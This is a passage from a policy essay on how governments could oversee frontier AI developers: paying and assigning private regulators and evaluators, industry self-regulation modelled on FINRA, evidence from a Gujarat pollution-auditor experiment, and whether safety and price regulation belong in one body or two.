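Hadfield and Clark also cite two failures of private checking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on the manufacturer's own staff and lacked the money to supervise them. Hadfield and Clark conclude that their model can't make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate the regulators.

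That supervision is harder because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a good private regulator keeps each client's risk of a serious accident at 2% a year, and a lax one lets it rise to 4%. If each regulator has two clients, the government would expect an accident about every 25 years under the good regulator and every 12 or 13 under the lax one. It can't wait that long to find out which regulator is lax. It could instead ask developers to plant known weaknesses in test systems and see which regulators find them.

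*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to compare two ways the government could pay private regulators. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct. This makes the market likely to collapse, since a regulator whose clients behave well earns nothing and has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. It would also set regulators against the companies' own safety staff, who are often their best allies. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator except one that missed unsafe conduct it should have found. If skipping a thorough test saves a regulator $10 million, and the government discovers one in five of the resulting misses, the regulator must stand to lose more than $50 million for each discovered miss to make skipping the test unprofitable.

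Another design is a self-regulatory body for the whole industry. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

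Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because Congress passed the laws it enforces and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI has neither a comparable body of law nor such an agency. They also quote the campaign group Better Markets, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. The comparison is weaker still because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget. Expelling a developer would have a large effect on the budget of a body that drew most of its money from four of them.

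Developers have meanwhile made voluntary agreements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

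The right to publish without a veto matters a lot because it stops a developer from suppressing a bad report. But these agreements are between companies and organisations that depend on their cooperation, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its conclusions without being asked. The law could remove some of this pressure. Anthropic's draft bill, though, would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, and the company has promised to rewrite parts of the bill after criticism.

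The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking a pollution reading is also easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model is safe.

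For frontier AI, a levy on licensees should pay the evaluators. The regulator should assign them, and only the regulator should be able to dismiss them, and it should have to state its reasons. The developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest. Evaluators would publish after a short period for redactions, and the regulator would see the full text and settle disputes. This gives up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because developers could no longer choose a cheaper regulator. With only four large customers, that competition would probably have been weak anyway, and much of it might have been over leniency.

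### One regulator or two?

If a government controlled price as well as safety, it could give both jobs to one regulator or divide them between two. A single regulator can settle conflicts between the two jobs. Suppose instead that a safety regulator orders the $200 million measure and a separate price regulator lets the developer recover only half the cost. The developer has to find the other $100 million, and may do so by cutting precautions that nobody inspects. When the rail broke at Hatfield, one British body controlled Railtrack's charges and another inspected its safety. In 2006 the government gave both jobs to the rail regulator.

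Combining them can also lead a regulator to put other aims ahead of safety. The US Minerals Management Service collected the government's revenue from offshore oil and regulated drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the government broke up the agency, partly because its interest in revenue conflicted with its safety work. A single AI regulator might similarly hesitate to suspend a developer if doing so would raise prices the regulator had promised to keep down.

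Two regulators are also harder to capture. Laffont and David Martimort argued in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that an official who knows only part of a firm's business has less to offer it in return for favours. But two regulators duplicate work and may leave some matters uncovered.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would cover safety testing, competition and data protection together, because AI depends on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never regulated properly. They have a good case for pooling scarce expertise, but the agency could share its engineers and laboratories between two independent boards, one for safety and one for price. The safety board could halt a training run without the price board's consent. If the price board set a cap, the law should require the cap to cover the efficient cost of whatever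 the safety board had ordered.
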